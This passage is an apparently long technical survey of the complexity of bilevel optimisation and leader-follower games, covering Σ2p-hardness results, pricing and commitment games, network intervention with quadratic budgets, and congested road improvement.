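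Many bilevel problems probably lie outside NP, because checking a design requires predicting the response to it. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (Grüne and Wulf, 2023) gives an example of a game on a network. The first player has a budget of k points to delete, and the second player then looks for the largest remaining clique, a group of points that are all linked to each other. The problem is to decide whether the first player can leave no clique of more than t points, which requires deleting at least one point from every such clique. Checking a proposed set of deletions means ruling out every large clique in the remaining network, and no fast way of doing that is known.

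Questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some easily checked condition holds?" make up the class Σ2p, one level above NP. The clique game is Σ2p-complete, so it is as hard as any question in the class. Most theorists believe that Σ2p is strictly larger than NP.

### Yes-or-no choices from two linear problems

A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints, and polynomial-time algorithms can solve it. Two linked linear programs are harder because together they can express yes-or-no choices. Suppose the leader picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the follower then picks the largest y that satisfies

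> y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x.

The follower's reply is y = min(x, 1 − x). It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the leader's objective includes a large enough penalty on y, the leader will choose 0 or 1.

Take again project A, which costs 2 and adds 2 to welfare, and project B, which costs 5 and adds 10, with a budget of 3. Let a and b be the shares of each project that the leader funds. If the leader could fund part of a project, the best choice would be three fifths of B, for a gain of 6. Now add a follower who picks y₁ and y₂ to be as large as possible, with y₁ limited by a and 1 − a, and y₂ by b and 1 − b. The leader's problem becomes:

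> maximise 2a + 10b − 11(y₁ + y₂)
> subject to: 2a + 5b ≤ 3.

With the penalty, funding three fifths of B scores 6 − 4.4 = 1.6, funding all of A and a fifth of B scores 4 − 2.2 = 1.8, funding A alone scores 2, and funding nothing scores 0. These are the four corners of the affordable set, and the maximum lies at one of them because the penalised objective is convex in a and b. The leader therefore funds A alone, which is the right answer when the projects are indivisible.

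With many projects, this is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. If all costs, gains and the budget are whole numbers, a penalty larger than every project's gain multiplied by its cost is always large enough, and it has few enough digits to keep the translation short. A fast algorithm for linear bilevel problems would therefore also solve the knapsack problem quickly. The optimistic and pessimistic versions are equally hard because the follower has only one best reply to each of the leader's choices. The leader's choice here limits the follower's actions, as a road's capacity would, but does not change the follower's payoffs.

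### Linear bilevel problems

Jeroslow proved in 1985 that linear bilevel problems are NP-hard, as Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) recount in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*. Hansen and colleagues later proved that they remain NP-hard when the leader and follower have directly opposed objectives. Buchheim showed that the problems also belong to NP, which makes them NP-complete. A short proof of a "yes" answer can list which member of each complementarity pair is zero, because fixing those zeros leaves an ordinary linear program. Vicente and colleagues proved that even checking whether a given point is a local optimum is NP-hard.

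Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the problem remains NP-complete even if the leader controls a single number, such as one tax rate, and all variables lie between 0 and 1. In their construction, the leader picks θ, and the follower's best reply gives the base-3 digits of θ. For example, θ = 20/27 is 0.202 in base 3, which stands for true, false, true. The leader also requires every resulting w to satisfy |w − 1/2| ≥ 1/2, which leaves only 0 and 1. This constraint is closely related to the min(x, 1 − x) device. The remaining variables evaluate a logical formula, so the optimum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. Even approximating the optimum is therefore NP-hard. Searching over θ does not help, because a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, each with its own θ.

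The proof replaces the leader's constraint with a penalty, and Sugishita and Carvalho found that an earlier statement of this method lacks a necessary assumption. Suppose the leader wants u to be as low as possible but needs v ≥ 0, and the follower picks the smallest v that is at least −1 and at least u. The solution is u = v = 0. If the leader instead pays M for each unit by which v falls below zero, the leader can lower u without limit, because v never falls below −1 and so the penalty never exceeds M. Anyone who replaces a budget constraint with a penalty, as Henke and colleagues propose, should therefore check that the penalised problem is bounded. Finite limits on the design parameters and the followers' actions are enough to ensure this.

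### Prices, incentives and whole numbers

Pricing problems are closer to subsidy design, because the leader changes the follower's payoffs. *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Grüne, Henke and colleagues, 2025) describes a follower who packs a knapsack with items, some of which earn the leader a profit. The leader offers incentives on those items and keeps the profit minus the incentives paid. Suppose the follower has room for one item and has an item worth 3 to them, while the leader's item earns the leader 5. The leader offers 3, the follower takes the leader's item because ties go in the leader's favor, and the leader keeps 2.

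Grüne and colleagues prove that setting incentives for many items is Σ2p-complete for more than 50 kinds of follower problem, including the travelling salesman problem, that are each NP-complete by themselves. This confirmed conjectures by two earlier groups. In the original application, motorway tolls, the follower only has to find a shortest path, and the pricing problem is NP-hard. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of tolls is fixed. But Sugishita and Carvalho show that when the follower solves a general linear program, pricing is NP-complete even with a single leader variable. The leaders in these pricing problems have no budget cap and maximise their own profit, which incentives reduce.

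Whole-number choices at both levels also raise the problem's complexity to Σ2p. Jeroslow proved this for variables that are 0 or 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) settled the case of general integers, which had been open for over 40 years. The translation from a logical formula is fairly direct. The leader sets some of the formula's variables, s, and the follower then sets the others, t, to try to make the formula true. The leader wins if some choice of s makes the formula false for every t. For the formula "s and t", the leader wins by setting s to false. For "s or t", the leader loses because the follower can always set t to true.

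The paper also compares what happens when the number of variables on one side stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the problem grows.

| Type of variable | No limit | Few leader variables | Few follower variables | Few of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| 0 or 1 | Σ2p-complete | Δ2p-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Any integer | Σ2p-complete | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial |

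(Δ2p lies between NP and Σ2p and contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a solver for NP problems.) In every row, limiting the follower's variables helps more than limiting the leader's. A planner who sets one tax rate for a complicated economy may therefore face a harder problem than one who sets thousands of rates for a simple economy.

Until recently, researchers mostly proved Σ2p-completeness one problem at a time, because standard translations between problems preserve whether a solution exists, but a bilevel problem also depends on which of the follower's solutions is optimal. *Linear Objective Problems* (Grüne, Orlin and Wulf, 2026) defines translations that match the optimal solutions of two problems element by element. Its main theorem concerns min-max regret, where a planner minimises the worst shortfall against the plan that would have been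 best in hindsight. The pricing results rely on the same principle.

### How irregular the leader's objective can be

Let φ(x) be the leader's best result from each choice x, as W_best was for the subsidies in the stag hunt. The leader could follow the slope of φ if it were smooth, but Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove that φ can be almost any function even when the objectives at both levels are smooth. For a leader who minimises, φ can be any lower semicontinuous function with a closed domain. Such a function may have jumps, but its value at a point is never above the limit of nearby values.

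For example, let the follower choose y between −1 and 1 to minimise xy, and let the leader want y to be small. The follower chooses 1 if x is negative and −1 if x is positive, so φ jumps at x = 0 although both objectives are simple polynomials. Bolte and colleagues show that polynomial bilevel problems are Σ2p-hard to solve and can reproduce every function, including discontinuous ones, that a finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities can describe.

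Requiring the follower's problem to be convex shrinks this class very little. In the example, the follower's problem is already linear. Strong convexity does help, because it gives the follower a single best reply that changes smoothly with x.

### Several followers in a Nash equilibrium

When the followers play a game among themselves, the problem can be hard even if the leader has nothing to decide. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) recall in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* that finding a Nash equilibrium with near-optimal welfare is NP-complete, even in two-player games. An optimistic leader with a budget of zero faces exactly this task. Since this is a special case of maximising welfare on a budget, the general problem is NP-hard.

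The leader's problem can also be hard to approximate. A problem is in the class Poly-APX if some polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor of the optimum that grows no faster than a power of the input size. This guarantee is very loose, since the factor may be in the thousands for a moderately large game. *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti, 2017) shows that when two or more followers play a mixed Nash equilibrium, the leader's problem is not even in Poly-APX unless P = NP.

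The proof turns a logical formula into a game between two followers with m actions each. It is always an equilibrium for both followers to choose their last action, and other equilibria exist only if the formula is satisfiable. The leader has a single action and earns about 2ᵐ times as much in those other equilibria. An algorithm that estimated the optimistic leader's payoff to within a smaller factor could therefore be used to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Any fixed power of m is a small enough factor once m is large, because 2ᵐ eventually exceeds it.

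Restricting the followers to pure strategies simplifies the problem much more for an optimistic leader than for a pessimistic one. Coniglio and colleagues summarise the results for games whose payoffs are all listed in a table. "No polynomial factor" means that the problem is not in Poly-APX unless P = NP.

| Followers | Optimistic leader | Pessimistic leader |
|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial | Polynomial |
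| Two, pure strategies | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more, pure strategies | Polynomial | NP-hard, no polynomial factor |
| Two or more, mixed strategies | NP-hard, no polynomial factor | NP-hard, no polynomial factor |

If the followers play pure strategies, an optimistic leader can go through their joint actions one by one. For each joint action, a linear program finds the best leader strategy among those that make it an equilibrium, and the leader keeps the best result overall. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of followers, but so does the size of the payoff table that forms the input.

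A pessimistic leader has to consider every equilibrium that a strategy creates. In the proof for two followers, Coniglio and colleagues start from a network and look for a large independent set, a group of points with no links between them. Each of the leader's r actions stands for one point and has its own equilibrium, which exists only if the leader plays that action with at least a certain small probability. By mixing actions, the leader can create any of 2ʳ − 1 sets of equilibria. If any two of the chosen points are linked, the worst equilibrium gives the leader a negative payoff. The best strategy is to mix evenly over the largest independent set, which guarantees a payoff of (J − 1)/J for a set of J points. Computing the best strategy therefore solves the independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

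### Committing to a strategy and choosing payoffs

The leaders in these tables are players in the game who commit to a probability mix over their own actions and maximise their own payoff, whereas a leader who designs subsidies changes the payoffs of others. The pessimistic proof depends on the leader being able to mix, so it does not show that choosing subsidies is hard when players reach the worst pure equilibrium. The optimistic proof for mixed strategies applies to subsidy design more easily because its leader has only one action. Subsidy design, road improvement and budgeted contracts also have their own hardness proofs.

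*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and also promises payments that depend on the outcome. Finding the optimal commitment is NP-hard when two followers play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader, even if the leader has a single action and chooses only the payments. In the proof, the followers' actions represent the points of a network, and an equilibrium that is good for the leader exists only if the network contains a certain dense pattern, which payments cannot create. This is the most relevant hardness result for subsidies in a general game, although the leader maximises its own payoff minus the payments and has no budget cap.

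### Cases with fast algorithms

The payment problem is easy when there is one follower whose preferences the leader knows. For each outcome, the leader calculates how much the follower would gain by switching to their best alternative, sets the payment to exactly that amount, and compares the results. This takes one pass through the payoff table. If the leader is unsure of the follower's preferences, the problem becomes hard again, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

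Correlated equilibria also make the problem tractable, for any number of followers. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's model, the leader sends each follower a private recommendation and pays them for following it. The variables are the probability of each joint recommendation and the expected payment attached to each action. The equilibrium conditions stay linear when payments are added, so a single linear program finds the optimum. Expected welfare and expected total payments are also linear, so a leader can maximise welfare under a cap on average spending with a linear program as well.

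For example, in a prisoner's dilemma each of two players gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. With an average budget of 1, the leader can toss a coin, recommend cooperation to both players on heads and defection on tails, and pay each player 1 for cooperating. Expected welfare, not counting the payments, rises from 2 to 4. Each extra unit of budget would add 2 more, up to a budget of 2, where both always cooperate. The plan relies on the optimistic assumption, and it would break a hard cap of 1 because the leader pays out 2 on every heads.

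Other tractable cases restrict how the players interact. In a polymatrix game, every pair of players plays a separate two-player game, and a player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from these games. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) gives the example of a guard who protects an airport, a bank and a church against two gangs that do not affect each other. When followers interact only with the leader, as in this example, both the optimistic and pessimistic versions can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of followers. If the number of followers can grow, a simple algorithm still approximates the optimum within a polynomial factor, but the problem is as hard to approximate as any in Poly-APX. If the followers also interact with each other, the pessimistic version cannot be approximated within any polynomial factor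 in polynomial time, even with a fixed number of followers who play pure strategies.

In a singleton congestion game, each player picks one resource, such as a server or a road, and its cost depends on how many others pick it. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for both versions if all players have access to the same resources and costs rise with congestion. In that case the leader gains nothing by randomising. If players have access to different resources, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the problem within a polynomial factor unless P = NP, even when the leader has only one action. The leader again minimises its own cost, but Castiglioni and colleagues note that finding the equilibrium with the lowest total cost is also easy when everyone has the same resources.

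These exceptions remove much of what makes game design difficult. Followers don't need to coordinate with each other if their choices affect only the leader, and if they are obedient, their coordination problem is already solved.

### Hardness and practical problems

A hardness proof shows that any fast algorithm must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be very different from the games a planner meets. The hardness of the knapsack problem, for example, depends on costs with many digits. When the budget is a modest whole number, one can solve the problem quickly by tabulating the best gain for every smaller budget. By contrast, the integer bilevel problem of Sugishita and Carvalho remains Σ2p-complete even when every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1.

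Basilico and colleagues tested solvers on games with random payoffs, an optimistic leader and two mixed-strategy followers. Within an hour, the best solver found exact optima in some games with up to nine actions per player. With 40 actions each, it could still prove that no plan was more than 35% better than the one it had found, whereas the worst-case theorem allows far larger errors. But some structured games are harder. In one class of them, the same solver failed on two of ten instances with only eight actions per player. A faster solver that searches only for local optima typically reached 10% to 20% of the best payoff, even in small games.

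The difference between NP and Σ2p also affects which software a planner can use. Integer-programming solvers handle many large NP-complete problems well, and a planner can give them any problem with a compact formulation. A Σ2p-complete problem has no such formulation unless NP and Σ2p are equal, because the formulation would put the problem in NP. Grüne and colleagues cite a problem from voting theory that Kurz and Napel posed as a challenge to operations researchers. It has proved remarkably difficult even though its input is small. When followers make complicated discrete choices, simplifying the model of the followers is therefore likely to save the planner more computing time than reducing the number of subsidies.

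## An exact solution for network games with a quadratic budget

In some games the leader can find the best design with a few lines of algebra, however many followers there are. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019) solves the leader's problem for games in which each follower chooses how much effort to make, and neighbours' efforts in a network make that effort more or less worthwhile. Its examples include firms that invest in research, managers who need to coordinate, and people who collect information that their friends can also use.

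### The game and the leader's budget

Player i chooses an action aᵢ and receives the payoff

> aᵢ(bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ) − aᵢ²/2 + Pᵢ.

Here bᵢ is player i's standalone return, the value of a unit of effort when nobody else makes any, and gᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the strength of the link between i and j. A neighbour's effort makes player i's own effort more worthwhile if β is positive (the actions are strategic complements) and less worthwhile if β is negative (strategic substitutes). The term aᵢ²/2 is the cost of effort, and Pᵢ represents pure externalities, which are effects of other players' actions that change player i's payoff but not player i's best choice.

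Each player's payoff curves downwards in their own action, so the best response is where its slope is zero:

> aᵢ = bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ.

The equilibrium is a* = (I − βG)⁻¹b, where G is the matrix of link strengths and I is the identity matrix. It is unique if every eigenvalue of βG is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which keeps the players' reactions to each other from growing without limit. For example, suppose two players have a link of strength 1 and β is 0.5. If player 1's return rises by 1, player 1 adds 1 unit of effort, player 2 responds by adding 0.5, player 1 then adds another 0.25, and so on. In total, player 1's effort rises by 4/3 and player 2's by 2/3.

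The leader moves first and changes the returns from their starting values b̂ to new values b, subject to

> Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̂ᵢ)² ≤ C.

Doubling the change in one player's return therefore costs four times as much. Without pure externalities, the best-response formula reduces each player's equilibrium payoff to aᵢ²/2, so social welfare is half the sum of squared actions. Social welfare here includes players' direct gains from higher returns but not the leader's costs.

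More generally, Galeotti and colleagues require welfare to be w Σᵢ aᵢ² for some number w. In their information-gathering game, w is −1 because effort is a sign that people lack information. With a large enough budget, the leader gives everyone all the information they want, and effort falls to zero.

### Deriving the solution

Changing one player's return affects everyone else, so the leader cannot choose the changes player by player. Galeotti and colleagues get around this by working with the eigenvectors of G. An eigenvector is a pattern u of numbers, one per player, that G only rescales: Gu = λu, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. (In this section λ is not a price on spending. The shadow price is μ.) If the leader changes returns in the pattern u, the equilibrium actions change in the same pattern, multiplied by

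> 1/(1 − βλ).

A symmetric network of n players has n eigenvectors at right angles to each other, and any list of returns is a sum of them. Let cₗ be the amount of the ℓ-th eigenvector (scaled to length 1) in the starting returns, and let tₗ be the proportion by which the leader increases it. Write αₗ for the squared multiplier 1/(1 − βλₗ)². Because the eigenvectors are at right angles, both welfare and cost split into separate terms:

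> W = w Σₗ αₗcₗ²(1 + tₗ)²
> cost = Σₗ cₗ²tₗ².

A small increase in tₗ raises welfare at the rate 2cₗ²wαₗ(1 + tₗ) and cost at the rate 2cₗ²tₗ. At the optimum, the last unit of budget must buy the same welfare, μ, in every pattern. This gives wαₗ(1 + tₗ) = μtₗ, or

> tₗ = wαₗ/(μ − wαₗ).

Inserting these values into the budget gives one equation for the one remaining unknown:

> Σₗ cₗ² (wαₗ/(μ − wαₗ))² = C.

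When w is positive, μ must exceed every wαₗ. As μ rises from the largest of these values, the left side falls from infinity to zero, so exactly one μ fits each budget. This requires the starting returns to have a nonzero component along the most amplified pattern, as almost all do.

When w is positive, the leader maximises a function that curves upwards, which is usually a hard problem with many local optima. It is manageable here because the only constraint is also quadratic. When μ is above the largest wαₗ, welfare minus μ times the cost curves downwards, so a leader who pays a price μ per unit of cost has a single best choice. Unlike in the example of projects A and B, every budget has a price at which the leader spends exactly that amount.

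### Two players and a shadow price of 3

Suppose the two players above have starting returns of 1 and 0, respectively, and β = 0.5. The eigenvectors are the shared pattern (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and the opposed pattern (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. The game doubles any change in the shared pattern and shrinks any change in the opposed pattern to two thirds of its size. Since w is 1/2, wα is 2 for the shared pattern and 2/9 for the opposed one. The starting returns contain equal amounts of both patterns, so each c² is 1/2.

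The easiest method is to pick a shadow price and compute the corresponding budget. At μ = 3, the leader increases the shared pattern by a proportion of 2/(3 − 2) = 2 and the opposed pattern by (2/9)/(3 − 2/9) = 0.08. The cost is (2² + 0.08²)/2, or about 2.003. The leader adds 1.04 to player 1's return and 0.96 to player 2's.

| How the leader uses a budget of 2.003 | Added to the two returns | Equilibrium actions | Welfare |
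|---|---|---|---|
| Spends nothing | 0, 0 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Optimum | 1.04, 0.96 | 3.36, 2.64 | 9.13 |
| Same change for both | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.33, 2.67 | 9.12 |
| Everything on player 1 | 1.42, 0 | 3.22, 1.61 | 6.48 |
| Everything on player 2 | 0, 1.42 | 2.28, 2.55 | 5.85 |

Spending everything on one player does badly because the cost is quadratic, so raising one return by 1.42 uses as much of the budget as raising both by 1. The optimum slightly favours player 1 because welfare depends on squared actions, so some inequality between the actions increases it. The equal split produces slightly more total effort than the optimum, 6.003 compared with 6.

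The shadow price falls as the budget grows. It is about 16 at a budget of 0.01, because the first small changes use very little of the budget. It is 3 at a budget of 2.003 and 2.2 at a budget of 50. It never falls below 2, so in this model additional spending by the leader is always worthwhile.

### Complements and substitutes

Galeotti and colleagues prove that the sign of β determines which patterns the leader increases most, relative to their size in the starting returns. With complements, the multiplier is largest for the pattern with the largest eigenvalue. In a connected network, the entries of the corresponding eigenvector all have the same sign and measure eigenvector centrality, which is high for players with strong links to other central players. Raising these players' returns prompts the most further effort from others.

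When players' efforts are substitutes, the multiplier is largest for the smallest eigenvalue, whose eigenvector tends to have opposite signs for neighbours. The leader therefore raises some players' returns and lowers their neighbours' returns. If the leader raised the returns of two neighbours, each one's extra effort would discourage the other's, wasting part of the budget.

Changing β to −0.5 in the two-player game swaps the roles of the two patterns. With the same budget, the leader adds 1.04 to player 1's return and subtracts 0.96 from player 2's, and welfare is again 9.13. But player 2's action is now −2.64, which makes sense if actions are measured relative to some normal level, but not if they are hours of work. If actions have to be at least zero, the leader does best by spending the whole budget on player 1, and welfare reaches only about 2.92. Galeotti and colleagues note that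 their solution respects this limit for small enough budgets if the starting actions are positive, but player 2's starting action here is already negative.

A leader who gets the sign of β wrong loses most of the benefit. Adding 1.04 and 0.96 when β is actually −0.5 gives a welfare of only 2.17, even when negative actions are allowed.

### Small budgets, large budgets and the spectral gap

As the budget shrinks towards zero, μ grows without limit, and the proportions tₗ become proportional to αₗ. In the two-player game with complements, the proportional increase in the shared pattern is then nine times that in the opposed one, which gives 5 units of change for player 1 for every 4 for player 2. If the starting returns consist mostly of a weakly amplified pattern, a leader with a small budget may put most of its effort into that pattern.

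With a large budget, the most amplified pattern takes over. At a budget of 50 the changes in the two-player game are 5.06 and 4.94, and the starting difference between the players hardly matters. Galeotti and colleagues call an intervention "simple" if it spends the whole budget on the one most amplified eigenvector. The equal split in the table is an example. For complements with w positive, they prove that the optimum beats the simple intervention by less than a factor of 1 + ε if

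> C > (2‖b̂‖²/ε) · (α₂/(α₁ − α₂))²,

where ‖b̂‖² is the sum of squared starting returns, and α₁ and α₂ belong to the two largest eigenvalues. The difference between these eigenvalues is the spectral gap. In the two-player game, a budget of 3.125 guarantees a result within 1%. The guarantee is cautious: at 2.003 it allows a loss of about 1.6%, while the actual loss is 0.1%.

The required budget can be far larger in a network of two weakly linked communities. Suppose four players form two pairs with links of strength 1 inside each pair, and each player also has a link of strength 0.1 to one member of the other pair. The two largest eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.9. With β = 0.5 and the same ‖b̂‖² of 1, the budget that guarantees 1% is about 820. The leader has two almost equally good options, raising everyone's returns or raising one pair's and lowering the other's, and the best combination depends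 on the starting returns.

For substitutes, the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues plays the same role. Galeotti and colleagues compare two similar-looking networks. In the first, the players divide into two sets with links only between the sets, and the two smallest eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64. The second has no such division, and its two smallest eigenvalues are −2.62 and −2.30. With β = −0.1 and equal starting returns, the same guarantee requires about 23 times the budget in the second network.

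The simple intervention is useful to a leader with limited information because it requires only the network and the sign of β. In the two-player game, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the equal split unchanged but increases its predicted welfare from 9.12 to about 14.2. A leader can therefore be fairly confident about whom to target and still badly misjudge the resulting welfare.

### Testing the assumptions

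The symmetry of the network matters least. If i influences j more than j influences i, the singular value decomposition of I − βG gives the same formulas with different multipliers, though the leader still has to know every link.

The condition for a unique equilibrium excludes coordination problems like the stag hunt. Players here respond smoothly to each other, so even a small budget has some effect. The method is therefore better suited to increasing an activity that is already under way than to moving a group from one equilibrium to another.

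Welfare is not always proportional to squared actions. When friends smoke, for example, each person's smoking encourages the others to smoke and also harms them. If each unit of one player's action lowers the other's payoff by γ in the two-player game, the leader raises the sum of the two returns when γ is below 1 and lowers it when γ is above 1. Galeotti and colleagues can still solve such cases if every player has the same total strength of links, because the extra terms then affect only the shared pattern. A leader who wants the largest total action, rather than the largest total payoff, targets players by Bonacich centrality, which counts all the direct and indirect routes by which a player influences others and gives less weight to longer routes. This ranking can differ considerably from the one for total payoff.

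The quadratic cost is the assumption that matters most. Galeotti and colleagues show that, for small budgets, the solution holds for any smooth cost that treats players alike, has no interaction between players near zero, and curves upwards there. But if the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, the best plan changes only one player's return. With a budget of 2 in the two-player game, adding 2 to player 1's return gives a welfare of 10, while adding 1 to each player's return gives 9.11. This happens because welfare curves upwards in the returns, so a mixture of two plans is never better than the better of the two. With a linear cost, concentrating the change on one player also uses no more of the budget than spreading it.

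The result also depends on what the budget pays for. A quadratic cost is plausible for training or equipment that gets harder to improve. If the leader instead pays players for each unit of effort, the cost depends on how much effort they make. At the optimum in the table, subsidies of 1.04 and 0.96 per unit would cost about 6.03, three times the nominal budget. If those payments are not counted as welfare, the players' total payoff would be 3.10 instead of 9.13, which is still better than 1.11 but by a much smaller margin.

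Galeotti and colleagues do derive a quadratic cost from cash payments in one setting. Each node is a large population whose members decide whether to take part in something, and their personal costs of doing so are spread evenly. The leader knows everyone's cost and pays each recruit just enough to make them indifferent. The payment needed rises steadily from almost nothing as more people are recruited, so the total bill grows with the square of the change. However, the 2019 version of the paper keeps the earlier welfare formula, which overstates the benefit because recruits who are exactly indifferent gain nothing. The correct total payoff is ½ Σᵢ (aᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the change for population i. With the numbers from the table, it would be 4.10 rather than 9.13. The eigenvector method still works for the corrected objective, but with different multipliers.

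### Unknown returns and very large networks

Galeotti and colleagues prove that a leader who knows the network but not the players' returns, and who can only add fixed amounts to those returns, should act as if every return equalled its expected value. Expected welfare depends on the averages and variances of the returns, and adding a fixed amount does not change the variances. Suppose player 1's starting return is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The leader should still add 1.04 to player 1's return and 0.96 to player 2's, which raises expected welfare from 2.22 to 10.24. The result assumes that the players know all the returns when they act.

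In a very large network, the leader may not be able to observe every link or compute every eigenvector. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2025) replaces the list of links with a graphon, a function that gives the strength of interaction between any two players on a continuous line. The players also act over time and under uncertainty. The paper proves that the leader then has exactly one optimal intervention, and that this intervention is close to optimal in large finite networks drawn from the same graphon, with explicit bounds on the error. When payoffs are quadratic, the eigenvector solution still applies, and it can be simpler because a graphon may have only a few distinct eigenvalues that matter, even when the finite network has thousands of players.

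### Changing the links as well

A leader may also be able to change the network, for instance by funding joint research between firms. In *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks*, Kor and Zhou (2022) let the leader split one quadratic budget between returns and link strengths, with an upper limit on each link. When the budget is small and the starting returns are zero, the leader should spend almost all of it on returns, because spending on links grows only with the square of the budget. The leader changes each link in proportion to the product of the two players' entries in the most amplified eigenvector.

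With a large enough budget, the starting network does not affect the shape of the optimal one. For complements, the leader raises every link to its limit. For substitutes, the leader divides the players into two halves, raises every link between the halves to its limit and removes every link within them. If four players start in a ring with links of strength 1 and β = 0.2, also adding the two missing links eventually raises welfare to 2.25 times what changing returns alone achieves as the budget grows.

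But Kor and Zhou prove that choosing the best two halves is NP-hard, even when all the starting returns are equal. Changing links can also make payoffs less equal at moderate budgets. In a five-player example, an inequality index, which is zero when all payoffs are equal, stays at 0.00114 if the leader changes only returns. If the leader also changes links, the index rises to 0.00185 at a budget of 4 and falls to zero at a budget of 8.

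In practice, players often choose their own links. *Network Interventions* (Dasaratha and Shah, 2026) studies a game of complements in which players choose both effort and links, and a leader can subsidise both. The leader's budget caps the subsidies paid in equilibrium, which avoids the problem with quadratic costs. The leader's objective can be any function that increases with everyone's actions, not necessarily social welfare.

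Whether the leader should subsidise a link depends on s, the value of the link to each player when neither makes any effort. If s is zero or positive, the optimal policy does not subsidise the link. If s is negative and the leader subsidises the effort of two linked players, it should subsidise their link as well. Both results hold for any quadratic cost of forming links.

To see why, suppose the leader slightly raises the subsidy on a link. Certain small increases in the two players' effort subsidies would have the same effect on everyone's actions. But the link subsidy costs more, by an amount proportional to s plus any existing subsidies on the link, because the leader also pays for the part of the link that the players would have formed for its own sake. When s is negative, this extra cost can be negative, and then the link subsidy is cheaper. So a school that wants students to study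 more might pay to connect students who would otherwise never meet, but should not pay natural friends to spend time together.

The conclusion reverses if players form links without thinking about the effort game, as students may do when they choose friends. When spillovers are close to the point where effort would grow without limit, Dasaratha and Shah find that the leader should subsidise only links. This result applies to a narrow range of cases, because the budget has to shrink towards zero as spillovers approach that point, or the leader could produce unlimited effort. Before choosing what to subsidise, a leader would need evidence of why people form links, which cannot be inferred from the network itself.

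### Several leaders with separate budgets

Cities or departments often have their own budgets. *Interventions in Network Games with Community Structure* (Jin and Liu, 2021) divides the players into groups, each with a planner who controls part of the money. Each planner's budget then has its own shadow price. If the planners all want to maximise total welfare and can transfer money to one another, they should do so until the shadow prices are equal.

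Even selfish planners may want to give money away. In an example from Jin and Liu, two players again have β = 0.5 and a link of strength 1, but both start with a return of 1. Each player has a planner who cares only about that player. Planner 1 has a budget of 25, and planner 2 has a budget of 0.

| Budgets of planners 1 and 2 | Equilibrium actions | Payoffs | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 0 | 8.67, 5.33 | 37.6, 14.2 | 51.8 |
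| 16 and 9 | 9.33, 8.67 | 43.6, 37.6 | 81.1 |
| 12.5 and 12.5 | 9.07, 9.07 | 41.1, 41.1 | 82.3 |

If planner 1 gives away 9, it can still raise its own player's return by 4 instead of 5, and planner 2 can raise the other player's return by 3. The resulting extra effort more than compensates player 1. Planner 1 would do best for itself by giving away 5, which is much less than the equal split that maximises total welfare would require.

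Jin and Liu also simulated networks of 50 players in two groups, and found that selfish planning usually did almost as well as cooperation under the same budgets. The exception was networks with small budgets where most links ran between the groups and had negative effects. Their proof that the planners always reach a unique equilibrium treats the maximisation of an upward-curving function as if it were a convex problem. The theorem fails when all starting returns are zero, because reversing the sign of every change then gives the same payoffs.

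## Approximation guarantees for improving congested roads

Galeotti and colleagues could find an exact solution because both welfare and the leader's cost were quadratic. Deciding how to spend money on roads is harder because travellers switch routes and some improvements make every journey longer. Theorists have instead found fast algorithms with a proven approximation ratio, which limits how much worse the result can be than the best one. With a ratio of 4/3, travellers' delay is at most 4/3 of what it would be under the best plan.

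### Wardrop equilibrium

In a routing game, a fixed amount of traffic crosses a network, and each traveller is a negligible share of that traffic. Everyone takes the fastest route given the routes others choose. In the resulting Wardrop equilibrium, named after a 1952 paper by J. G. Wardrop, all the routes in use between the same two places take equally long and no unused route is faster. The leader wants to minimise average delay and does not count the money spent on roads as a welfare loss.

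*The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing* (Bhaskar, Ligett and Schulman, 2018) studies a leader with a hard budget. In the simplest version of the model, a link carrying flow x has an affine delay, x/c + b, where b is the travel time when the link is empty and c is its conductance, which is higher for links that slow down less as traffic grows. Each unit of money raises a link's conductance by a fixed amount, which is 1 in the examples below unless stated otherwise.

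Beckmann and colleagues showed in 1956 that the equilibrium flows minimise a convex function, which for affine delays is

> Σ (x²/(2c) + bx), summed over all links.

The followers' problem is therefore easy to solve. The flow on each link is also unique, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the leader's problem are the same. But the leader wants to minimise the total delay, which is Σ (x²/c + bx). Travellers together act like a planner who counts only half of the congestion, because each ignores the delay they cause to others.

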